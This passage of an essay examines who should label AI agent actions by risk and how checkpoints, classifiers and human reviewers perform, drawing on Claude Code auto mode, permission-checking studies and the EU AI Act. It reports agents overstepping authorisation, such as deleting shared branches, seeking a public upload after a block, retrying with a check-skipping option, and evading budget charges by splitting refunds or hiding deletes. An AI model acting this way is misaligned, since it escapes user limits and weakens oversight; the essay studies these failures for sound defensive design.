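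More careful drafting changes which cases are unclear but doesn't eliminate them. The finance team could define "send outside" as giving information to anyone the company doesn't employ. That clearly covers an email to a newspaper, but it's less clear how it applies to a contractor with a company email address, a subsidiary in another country, or a calendar invitation whose title reveals the quarter's profit to a guest. The team can settle each of these with another clause, but that clause will also contain general words, which can be unclear in turn. *Metis AI* (2026) describes the problem as a norm not determining how it applies in new cases.

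Lawmakers leave some legal terms vague on purpose. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the examples of "reasonable" and "good faith", which are left open so that judges can consider the circumstances. It still lists tax, financial regulation and data protection among the fields where people can usefully turn rules into code.

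Software may therefore still be able to apply a list whose terms have open texture, and most cases may be clear. Hart warned against preoccupation with the penumbra of doubtful cases, and *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) repeats the warning to researchers who neglect the many clear legal rules that a machine could apply consistently. Most of what a finance agent does in a week, such as paying suppliers, is probably in the core of clear cases.

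Software handles doubtful cases differently from people. A park keeper who sees a tank on a plinth will notice that it is an odd sort of vehicle and may ask someone. A lookup table returns a label for the calendar invitation as quickly as for the email, and if the table classes invitations as "write", the profit figure goes out without anyone having decided that it should. People have to exercise the judgement that Hart assigned to judges either when they write the table or when they review the cases it handled badly.

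Courts reduce the uncertainty by deciding cases, since each decision shows how to resolve the next dispute of the same kind. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) stresses this part of Hart's account. An operator can do the same by recording that invitations to outside guests count as "send outside". Software can also check that a labeller has considered the recipients, the contents and the access settings, even if it can't tell whether the labeller weighed them correctly. *Closing the Loop* makes a similar argument about legal reasoning.

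Doubtful cases may make up a larger share of an agent's work than of all possible actions, because training can favour whichever route has the less restrictive rule. An operator who measured how often doubtful cases arise before training had this effect would underestimate their later frequency.

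## Who should assign the category?

A calendar invitation that reveals the quarter's profit could be labeled "write" or "send outside", and the choice may depend on who assigns the label. The possible assigners differ in how much they can find out about an action and in what they gain from a lenient label.

| Assigner | Information about the action | Interest in a lenient label | Speed and cost | Who answers for errors |
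|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting agent | The arguments, the request and the plan, but seldom the tool's code | Training to finish tasks can favour it | Immediate and almost free | The operator or the agent's developer |
| Tool maker | The code, but not the particular call | Fewer prompts make the tool more attractive | One label per version, so cheap | Usually nobody |
| Deploying organisation | Its own rules, contacts and accounts, but seldom the code | It saves time, but also bears the damage | Slow and expensive if staff review each call | The organisation |
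| Separate classifier | Whatever the operator passes to it | None of its own, but its vendor may want fewer interruptions | Usually seconds, at a small cost per call | The operator or the vendor, depending on their contract |
| Outside authority | Whatever it can demand, usually afterwards | Little | Often weeks or longer, and expensive per case | The authority, if someone can appeal |

The parties with the best information often gain the most from a lenient label. OpenHands accepts the acting agent's own rating, and toolmakers who could check their tools' code still publish descriptions that don't match it. A merchant's bank is more independent, but it earns fees from the merchants whose codes it assigns. An authority has less to gain, but it can't rule on an email in the few seconds before the agent sends it.

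The deploying organisation has the most balanced interest, because it wants the work done quickly but also suffers if a draft with unreleased figures reaches a newspaper. But its staff can't examine a thousand calls a day, so it has to write the rules and leave most of the labelling to someone else.

### When a false label pays

A penalty can keep a labeller honest even when a false label would benefit it. Let *g* be the gain from a false label, *q* the chance that someone detects it, and *F* the penalty. Lying pays if

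*g* > *qF*

Suppose a company that makes upload tools gains $2 from each false "read-only" label, because customers prefer tools that don't interrupt them. If a registry checks 1% of labels, it catches one false label in a hundred on average. Those hundred labels earn the company $200, so the penalty for each one caught has to exceed $200 to make lying unprofitable.

Imperfect checks raise that figure. If reviewers recognise only four out of five of the false labels they check, the chance of detection falls to 0.8% and the penalty must exceed $250. Checking 10% of labels without error would lower the threshold to $20. MCP imposes no fine for a false hint, so *F* is only the business a maker loses when users find out.

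An agent has no money to forfeit, so if it labels its own actions, somebody else has to pay the penalty for wrong labels. The developer is usually the best choice, because it can retrain the model. An operator can add checks or switch to another agent, but it may be unable to change the model. It could punish the agent by suspending its right to label its own actions for a month, but the operator's staff would then have to answer the extra prompts.

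In training, the developer can penalise the agent more directly by lowering its score for a false label. If the developer built the tasks and knows the correct labels, it can check every label the agent assigns. Then *q* is 1, and a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough. But the agent may not stay honest in ordinary work, where hardly anyone checks. Shang and colleagues found that models often acted less safely when nobody could review an action beforehand.

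The condition also assumes that the labeller weighs gains against losses. A penalty doesn't directly prevent honest mistakes, but it gives whoever would be penalised a reason to look for them.

### Claude Code's separate classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). In auto mode, a separate model decides instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans in August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

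A fixed list still determines which actions need the classifier. File reads and searches bypass it because they change nothing. So do edits inside the project folder, since the user can review them through version control. The classifier handles shell commands, web requests, outside tools, work handed to other agents, and changes elsewhere on the computer.

Actions that match a user's own "always allow" rules also skip the classifier, unless the rule is too broad, as many are. As of June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as one allowing any Python program. Auto mode ignores these rules. Users evidently don't always write careful categories when they have to answer a prompt for every action the categories don't cover.

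Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent writes a command that deletes them from the shared server. The classifier first answers yes or no without written reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the command, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step. It compares the command with more than twenty block rules, then with a list of exceptions, and finally with the user's request. It should block this deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

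The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier that, say, the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It removes the outputs because they may contain an attacker's instructions. Adding both back made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised. The classifier missed the fewest overeager actions when it received only the tool calls, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

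Because of this restriction, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that number in a reply or made it up.

Anthropic reported these error rates in March 2026:

| Test set | Size | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls from Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
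| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but misses more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused them or a later review had flagged them, so the test leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may be worse at catching those.

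In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly categorised the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. This error resembles that of Jing and colleagues' guardrails, which approved refunds that nobody had authorised.

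After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the decision. Control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, as the finance team would want if its agent looked for another route.

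The classifier is separate from the agent, but Anthropic makes both. The company promotes auto mode partly because it lets the agent work longer without interruption, so it has a commercial reason to keep false blocks low. The two models may also make the same mistakes. Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier prevents them from influencing its decision, but this doesn't help if both models misread the user's request in the same way.

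### People and the classifier on the same commands

For its August 2026 study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. At some point, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt per tester with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 (89%).

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. If a tester had reviewed everything the classifier let through, the two together would have missed 110 commands instead of 116. People added almost nothing as a second check, at least when they had to answer a stream of similar prompts. They also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as the session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

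Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code. A developer whose own database was at risk might check more carefully. But Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97% of permission prompts, so the inattention probably isn't limited to the experiment. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so people may be better at judging an agent's overall plan than at labelling each step.

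Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users may choose different modes for different work and a model graded the harm.

Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic, attacked the classifier by inserting artificial misbehaviour into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never received.

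### Harm that the command text doesn't reveal

Independent tests have been less favourable. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 682 coding tasks in which the obvious way to meet the request would cause harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran without approval. On another 102 tasks, which hid the harm inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. They used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so these aren't error rates for the product Anthropic ships. The agent without approval also ran in different surrounding software, so the comparison is only approximate.

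The hidden-harm tasks show why a separate classifier may lack information even when it has no reason to be lenient. The command "make clean" runs the cleanup instructions in a project file. It deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A classifier that receives only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

Wu and colleagues built Caper, which runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command with the network disconnected, and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why. Inside Claude Code, replacing the built-in classifier with Caper reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0% on the 682 tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-harm tasks. This comparison is fairer because both setups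 used the same agent and approving model.

The report of effects also prevented needless blocks. Each hidden-harm task was paired with one that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper's approving model blocked the command in 61.8% of these harmless tasks without the report and in 1.0% with it. A decision typically took 3.2 seconds, and the model cost about two cents per task.

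This method suits shell commands whose effects stay on one machine. An email can't be tested this way because it can't be taken back once sent, and a program could detect the test environment and delay its harmful actions. For the quarterly report, the checkpoint would still need to identify the recipients before anything is sent.

### Permissions that nobody had stated

A classifier also needs to know what the organisation permits. In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). The agents worked through 128 software operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. An answer key specified what each agent was allowed to change, but the requests often left this unclear. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old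 files without telling it to delete only the user's own.

The agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 and Codex's approved 78 of 84. Claude Code's checker also blocked 19 of 52 permitted actions. In this sample, none of the checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

But 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool output, so the checkers could only have guessed those rules. Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, such as that the agent could delete only files belonging to a certain person and component. They then submitted the same actions to the same checkers.

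| Product | Forbidden actions approved, original request | With the scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The sentence reduced both kinds of error, which changing the threshold can't normally do. Stronger models didn't reliably help. OpenAI's stronger model approved 82 of Codex's 84 forbidden actions, compared with 77 for the default model in a repeat of the test. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a second-stage verdict, which the product treats as a block. These refusals also blocked many more permitted actions.

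Claude Code's checker also varied between runs, approving 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs, even though the original requests stayed the same. A lookup table would have given the same answer each time.

Stating the scope also changed the agents' behaviour. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed a forbidden action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. For ordinary work, telling the agent the limits may prevent more harm than improving the checker.

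Some errors remained because the checker couldn't identify the target. A command to cancel job 4182 doesn't show whose job it is. In tests of several models where the scope was stated, checkers that couldn't see tool outputs approved 60% of forbidden job cancellations, while those that could see them approved 4%. This is an argument against withholding all tool outputs, but passing them on lets an attacker's text reach the checker. A reasonable compromise is for the checkpoint to look up a few facts itself, such as a job's owner. Anthropic has moved in this direction by having its classifier check whether a code upload's destination is public or private.

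Codex made a different mistake. In one run with the scope stated, its checker rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as having little authorisation, but still approved 16 of the 30 that it also rated as medium-risk. The labels were right, but the rule for them was too lenient, so the remedy is to change *p*, not *c*.

Yang and colleagues took their scope statements from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. A real company would have to write its own, and some would be wrong or out of date. The tasks were also deliberately ambiguous, so 54% isn't an estimate of how often Claude Code's checker misses dangerous actions in ordinary use. It also isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Even so, the company seems the right party to state what is permitted, because neither the classifier nor the tool's maker can determine whose files an employee may delete.

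### Self-classification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lets some companies classify their own products. AI systems used for purposes listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, normally count as high-risk and carry extra duties. The Act classifies whole systems instead of single actions, but a company that builds a system, like a tool maker, has an interest in choosing the lighter category.

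The rule appears in the European Commission's *Article 6*. A provider can decide that its listed system isn't high-risk if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
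- It does preparatory work for an assessment covered by the list.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. So a program that sorts job applications by language might qualify for the exemption, while one that uses personal data to predict which applicants will perform well would not.

A provider that labels its system as not high-risk has to document its reasoning before selling or using the system, register the system in an EU database, and give the authorities the documents if they ask. Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, a national authority that has sufficient reason to doubt the label evaluates the system. If the authority finds the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the rules for high-risk systems by a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if the authority establishes that it mislabeled the system to avoid those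 rules.

This makes the deterrent weaker than it appears. Under that procedure, a provider whose mistake looks honest and who complies on time pays no fine for the wrong label, so *F* may be close to zero even when the authority finds the error. That is fair to a provider that misunderstood a difficult rule, but a dishonest provider can also claim to have misunderstood it.

The dispute so far has been about registration. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to stop requiring it for systems that providers had themselves classed as exempt. The EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, objected, and lawmakers kept a simpler version of the requirement, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a July 2026 memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss. The two bodies had a good case, because without a register an authority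 would struggle to find the exempted systems, let alone check a sample of them, so *q* would depend mostly on complaints.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, removed two items from the registration form but kept the duties to register and document. It also postponed the rules for listed high-risk systems, including this exemption, until 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how often providers choose the wrong label.

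The Commission's draft guidelines interpret the exemption narrowly. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the guidelines require assessing an agentic system as a whole, so it can't use the exemption merely because each part qualifies. Freshfields, another law firm, notes a limited exception for separable parts that do only procedural or preparatory work and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose. Assessing the whole system would stop a provider from dividing a hiring agent into a program that reads applications, one that compares them and one that drafts rejections, and then claiming that each performs only a narrow task.

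### Declaring, checking and appealing

No single party has good information, neutrality and enough time, so it makes sense to divide the work. Customs systems already do this. Importers declare a tariff code, officials check some shipments, and courts hear appeals. For agent tools, the maker could declare a label for each version, a registry could check a sample of labels against the tools' code, and an independent panel could settle disputes.

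Checking only a sample of labels could save a lot of money. If a registry held 100,000 tools and a proper review cost $50, checking all of them would cost $5 million, while checking 1% would cost $50,000. But a small sample needs a heavy penalty to deter false labels, and reviewers make mistakes. An honest maker with 10,000 labels would have about 100 of them checked. If reviewers wrongly condemned one in fifty, the maker would owe about two penalties of more than $200 each. Without an appeal, honest makers might label everything as dangerous to avoid penalties, and users would get more needless prompts.

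Appeals, like cardholders' complaints about merchant codes, won't reveal labels that are too lenient. The registry should therefore check "read-only" labels more often than "destructive" ones. It should also check some tools at random to measure how common false labels are overall.

Sampling works less well for individual actions. If the finance team reviewed 1% of its agent's emails each Friday, it would usually miss a leaked draft, and would find any others too late to stop them. The sample would still help the team measure how often the classifier is wrong, including on the actions it allowed.

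Auto mode already divides the job of assigning categories among Anthropic, the user and a classifier. Anthropic's fixed list exempts some actions, users add narrow rules, and the classifier judges the rest. After repeated blocks, the user takes over and can overrule the classifier. Since people approve nearly every routine prompt, they could approve actions that the classifier was right to block, though they may pay more attention to a rare and specific question. Anthropic has put some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, in a category that the classifier is designed never to approve. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

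For the quarterly report, the company could name the auditors and allow them to receive only the final version. The storage tool's maker would declare that uploads can expose files to others, and the checkpoint would look up who can open the folder. A classifier would compare those facts with the company's rule and send doubtful cases to someone on the finance team who isn't waiting for the task to finish. If the wrong people still received the report, the company should be accountable to anyone harmed, since it chose the agent, the tools and the classifier. It could recover the cost from a vendor that had supplied a false label if their contract allowed it.

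## What should happen to an action that fits no category?

An agent may do something that fits no category, however well the company divides the labelling. For example, it might give the auditors a guest account on the folder that holds the quarterly report. The checkpoint could block the action, refer it to a person, wait for more information, carry out a harmless substitute, apply the rule for the most similar category, or let the action run and record it.

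### Refusing by default

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder advised designers to deny access to anything unless someone had granted it. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. They argued that this rule makes mistakes easier to notice. When a designer forgets to permit something legitimate, the system refuses it and people soon find out, whereas a failure to forbid something dangerous may go unnoticed because ordinary work carries on.

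Refusing the guest account would keep the auditors waiting, but it should also reveal that the list has no category for granting access. This works well when the user is a person who complains. An agent may instead upload the report to another folder without mentioning the refusal, and the finance team won't learn about the gap unless the system records the refusal and somebody reads the record.

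Refusing by default also makes an agent harder to manipulate. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. The agent's actions had to pass a checkpoint, made by Uchibeke's company, that denies any capability missing from the agent's signed permit. At the easiest level, where the permit allowed almost anything, 74.6% of attempts succeeded. At the hardest level, none of 879 did, despite a $5,000 prize. However, that level gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so legitimate transfers would have failed too. The contest shows that persuading the model isn't enough to get past the checkpoint, but it doesn't measure how much useful work a default of refusal prevents.

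### Recording what the agent tried

Oswal and Cadeddu use each refusal to find a gap in the list. Suppose the agent asks to run an action called "grant access". The checkpoint finds no definition, refuses, and records the attempt. An operator sees the record and writes a definition, after which the organisation's policy can permit or forbid the action. The next attempt succeeds only if someone has also written a rule that permits it.

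The record has one row for each type of action in each organisation, however many times the agent attempts it. A person usually stops after reading an error message, but an agent may retry hundreds of times. If every attempt added a row, an agent stuck in a loop could fill the table and make the other entries hard to find.

The row contains the names of the action's parameters but none of their values. Nobody has decided which parts of an undefined action are confidential, and the system has no way to distinguish a folder name from a password or a patient's diagnosis. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore gave the table no column for values. The drawback is that the finance team would see that an agent had tried to grant access using parameters called "folder" and "person", but not which folder or person. That is enough to show that a category is missing, but the team may have to ask the agent's user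 what the agent was trying to do before writing a sensible rule.

If the recorder fails, the action is still refused, and the operator loses one piece of information. Losing the record would be much worse in a system that allowed unknown actions, since the record might be the only sign that anything had happened. Such failures can last a long time. Oswal and Cadeddu say that another component of their system, meant to verify signed records, verified none for fifty days while reporting that it was ready.

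The paper has no measured results, so it doesn't show how quickly operators define new actions or how many refused actions turn out to be useful. If an agent needs a new action ten times a day and the operator takes a week to define it, the system will refuse about seventy useful attempts before it allows one.

### Asking a person

Many systems refer actions that fit no category to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual order, in which the checkpoint applies its deny rules, then its allow rules, and refers the remaining actions to a person. OpenHands prompts the user by default about actions whose risk level is UNKNOWN.

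A person may recognise that a guest account for the auditors is reasonable, even though no rule for the five categories could establish that. But the person needs to know what the action will do, and approval prompts often don't explain it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the agent's actions had automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information (some cases involved both).

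These are reports of failures, so they can't show how often review works, but they suggest that a prompt for an unfamiliar action should describe the action's effect. "Give two people outside the company access to this folder until Friday" is much easier to judge than a command with an account number in it.

### Waiting for more information

A checkpoint may lack only one fact it needs to classify an action. Suppose the finance team requires approval for uploads to folders that outsiders can open, but the storage service hasn't yet returned the folder's sharing settings. Refusing the upload would be premature, and a human reviewer might not know the settings either.

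*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for checkpoints, proposes the verdict DEFER for this situation. The other four verdicts are allow, deny, modify and step up (wait for a person's approval). A checkpoint must return DEFER if a rule depends on information the session doesn't yet contain, if rules of equal priority conflict, or if the system's confidence in its decision falls below a set threshold. Unlike a step-up, a deferral can end without a person if software obtains the missing information.

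While the upload waits, so does any action that depends on it, such as an email telling the auditors where to find the report. Unrelated work, such as paying a supplier, should continue. If the information doesn't arrive before a time limit, the default is to deny the upload, and a compliant system may never allow it just because time has run out. The checkpoint also denies further actions once a set number are waiting, so an agent can't build up an endless queue. The log records why each action waited and how the wait ended.

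The specification would handle the upload well, since the sharing settings will probably arrive in a second. It helps less with the guest account, because waiting won't add "grant access" to the list. Unless a person or a better classifier resolves the case, deferring an action that fits no category only delays its refusal. Errico reports no tests of the verdict and lists the burden of resolving deferrals among the open problems.

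### Doing something harmless instead

A checkpoint can sometimes keep part of an action's value without its risk. For example, if the agent tries to send an email, the checkpoint can save it as a draft instead. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) includes such substitutes in a scheme borrowed from insurance.

The scheme sorts actions into seven classes and gives the agent a risk budget. Before an action runs, the checkpoint estimates how much more harm it could do than its safe substitute, and adds a margin for error. If the total fits within the remaining budget, the checkpoint deducts it and runs the action. Otherwise, it normally runs the substitute.

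| Class | Example | Charge | When the budget is too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | View an order | None | The action still runs |
| Additive write | Save an internal note | None | The action still runs |
| Small payment, up to a fixed cap | Issue a coupon | None | The action still runs |
| Modifying write | Change an address | Depends on the action | Record what would change, without changing it |
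| Destructive | Delete a database table | Depends on the action | Log the proposed deletion |
| Large payment | Issue a large refund | Depends on the action | Draft it for a person's approval |
| External commitment | Email a customer | Depends on the action | Pause and pass the request to a person |

Actions in the first three classes use none of the budget, because the substitute for each is the action itself and there is no difference to deduct. For the other classes, the amount used varies within a class, so a $50,000 refund uses more of the budget than a $5,000 one. An action that fits several classes is treated as an external commitment if it is one, and otherwise as a payment if it is one, because an obligation to an outsider is the hardest thing to reverse.

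The scheme assigns every action to one of seven classes, but an unfamiliar action can still land in the wrong one. Creating a guest account adds an entry to a list and removes nothing, so a labeller could reasonably call it an additive write. It would then run immediately at no charge. An "unknown" class would at least have stopped it.

Choosing a safe substitute also requires some information about the original action. A checkpoint can draft an email instead of sending it if it is built to handle email, but it can't produce a dry run for a tool whose effects are unknown. For a completely unknown action, the only safe substitute is probably a log entry, which amounts to refusing the action and recording it.

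### How the charges performed

Chen first replayed 360 recorded attempts by three models to change a database. Without the scheme, the average loss across the models was about $1,075. With a budget of 5,250 units, there was no loss. At 6,250 units, the average loss was about $227, but no destructive action ran. At 6,500 units, the agents deleted a table in 53.3% of the runs, and the average loss rose to about $947. The last 250-unit increase removed nearly all the protection because it brought the deletion within budget.

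In a live test on a real database, the same three models each ran two clean-up tasks five times. In one task, they could wrongly delete a table that looked unused, and in the other, rows wrongly marked as out of date. A budget of 500 units prevented every loss in all 30 runs. That was almost guaranteed, since deleting the table alone carried a charge of about 6,359. When Chen raised the budget to 6,500, both OpenAI models deleted the table in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two. The test therefore shows that the budget blocks actions whose charges would exceed it, but not that the charges are accurate, and a new kind of action has no history from which to estimate its charge.

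In a simulation of customer refunds, the average loss, including the cost of turning away legitimate customers, was $302 without the scheme, $52 with a budget of 400 units and $13 with 100 or less, so the strictest setting was the cheapest. But the simulation used only five invented cases, and the result depends on how much Chen assumed a lost customer was worth. Chen also replayed recorded shopping and airline tasks, but did not simulate what would have happened after a refusal. The budget needed to release half of the agent's weighted actions ranged from 289 units for the refunds to 6,457 for the database, so a budget that suits one job may be useless for another.

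Chen's stress tests found two ways for an agent to incur less than the proper charge. A $500 refund carried a charge of 675 units and exceeded a budget of 500, but ten $50 coupons gave away the same money with no charge. Chen fixed this by adding up payments to the same customer and calculating the charge for the whole group before any of them ran. A command to delete a table also got through when the agent sent it inside a general database request, because the checkpoint classified it as an external commitment and charged 230 units instead of 1,000. Having the checkpoint read the command inside the request fixed this in the test, but only for the patterns Chen had programmed.

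### Borrowing the nearest category

Customs officials classify goods that fit no heading with the goods to which they are "most akin". A checkpoint could likewise apply the rule for the most similar category immediately, but similarity can be hard to judge. Creating a guest account is mechanically like "write", which would be allowed to run, because it changes a setting in the company's own system. Its effect is closer to "send outside", which would have to wait, because strangers can then read the files.

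Chen handles unclear requests more cautiously. If the checkpoint can't determine which action the agent means, it finds up to five plausible interpretations and records the highest charge among them, without running the request. For example, a garbled request to remove a customer's account might mean archiving it or deleting it permanently, so the checkpoint would record the charge for permanent deletion. If no interpretation is plausible, the checkpoint records a failure without assigning a charge and counts it separately, so that a model that produces nonsense doesn't appear safe.

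A team could use the same idea for missing categories by applying the strictest rule among the categories the action plausibly resembles. The guest account would then wait for approval, as it should. The method becomes less useful as tools become more general. A program that the checkpoint can't analyse might resemble every category on the list, including payments, which the finance team forbids, so the method would always refuse it.

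### Allowing the action and recording it

The most permissive choice is to let the action run and review the log later. This doesn't interrupt useful work, but the review only helps if someone can still repair the damage. The approach is much better suited to editing a draft on the agent's own disk than to opening a guest account for the auditors, who may have downloaded the wrong report before anyone reads the log.

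Wu and colleagues tested an approach of this kind with YoloFS, a file system that lets agents undo their changes, with no approver to stop commands beforehand. On their 102 hidden-harm tasks, the agent undid changes at least once in 66 runs, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. The difference probably reflects whether the agent noticed the damage, since an agent has no reason to reverse a change that looks fine. Undo is therefore valuable for unknown actions on files, but someone or something still has to detect the mistake.

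### Choosing between the defaults

A rough calculation shows when each choice makes sense. Suppose 0.5% of unknown actions are harmful, each harmful action costs $10,000, each harmless one is worth $20, and each review costs $3. Call these *p*, *H*, *v* and *m*, and let *q* be the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops. The average costs per action are

allow: *pH* = 0.005 × $10,000 = $50

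refuse: (1 − *p*)*v* = 0.995 × $20 = $19.90

ask: *m* + (1 − *q*)*pH* = $3 + (1 − *q*) × $50

This assumes that reviewers never refuse anything harmless. In Anthropic's comparison, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and its classifier stopped 89%. At the human rate, asking costs about $46, which is hardly better than allowing everything. At the classifier's rate, asking costs $8.50 and is clearly the best of the three options.

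Yan's experiment gives a rate in between. Participants who reviewed every action individually approved 40.3% of the unrequested actions they saw and stopped the other 59.7%. At that rate, asking would cost about $23, slightly more than refusing. With these figures, asking is cheaper than refusing only if the reviewer catches more than about 66% of harmful actions.

The next table changes one assumption at a time, with costs to the nearest 50 cents.

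| Assumptions | Allow | Refuse | Ask, 13.6% caught | Ask, 59.7% caught | Ask, 89% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $50 | $20 | $46 | $23 | $8.50 |
| Only 0.1% are harmful | $10 | $20 | $11.50 | $7 | $4 |
| Harm costs $1,000 | $5 | $20 | $7.50 | $5 | $3.50 |
| Harm costs $100,000 | $500 | $20 | $435 | $204.50 | $58 |
| A harmless action is worth $200 | $50 | $199 | $46 | $23 | $8.50 |

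If harm costs $100,000, refusing is best even when a good reviewer is available, because the 11% of harmful actions the reviewer lets through cost too much. If harm is rare or costs little, refusing is the most expensive choice in the table. A substitute can compete with a good reviewer. For example, if a draft keeps half the value of sending the email and does no harm, it costs about $10 per action.

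The last row shows the cost of refusal when an agent finds a valuable new method. People use agents partly to solve problems in ways that nobody listed, and refusing by default blocks useful new methods along with dangerous ones. Under the original assumptions, refusing by default costs more than allowing by default once a harmless action is worth more than about $50. An action worth $20 by itself can easily exceed that value if a larger task can't continue without it.

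*p* is the least certain figure because the operator knows little about unknown actions, and their harmful share can rise if the agent looks for routes that the rules don't cover. The catch rates come from tests with dangerous coding commands and a simulated day's actions, so reviewers may do worse with unfamiliar actions. A cautious reviewer also refuses some harmless actions, and refusing a tenth of all harmless actions would add about $2 to the cost of asking.

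A single default is unlikely to suit every unknown action, because the checkpoint may still have information about the tool involved. The tool may run in a sandbox without a network connection, for example, or it may be able to reach the company's bank. The finance team could reasonably allow and record unknown actions in the first case, but refuse them in the second until someone has written a rule.

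### Outages and retries

If actions are refused by default, the agent also has to stop whenever the checkpoint breaks, because it can't get permission. Oswal and Cadeddu accept this, because a checkpoint that let everything through during a fault would leave the organisation unprotected until it was fixed. But an outage also blocks actions that do fit a category. If the finance team's agent takes 200 actions an hour and only ten have no category, an hour's outage still holds up all 200. The checkpoint therefore has to be at least as reliable as the most important work it controls.

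An operator could reduce the disruption by keeping a local copy of the rules for harmless reading. But the copy may go out of date, for example when a manager withdraws the agent's access to a folder. For this reason, Saltzer and Schroeder warned designers to be sceptical of remembered permissions.

Agents also try again after being refused. In Chen's live test with the small budget, the models made an average of 1.0 to 2.4 further proposals that carried a charge after the first denial. The model that persisted most on one task persisted least on the other, so an operator can't rely on choosing a less persistent model. In a case from Anthropic, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried it with an option that skipped the check. Claude Code's classifier blocks retries like this.

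Retries can undermine even a good reviewer. Suppose an agent submits a harmful action three times, and the reviewer has an independent 89% chance of stopping it each time. The chance that it gets through at least once is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%, and the average cost of asking rises from $8.50 to about $18. A reviewer who applied the same standard every time would do better, but reviewers are not always consistent. The checkpoint can help by recording each refusal and showing it whenever the agent submits a similar request.

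### Tired reviewers and crowded leftovers

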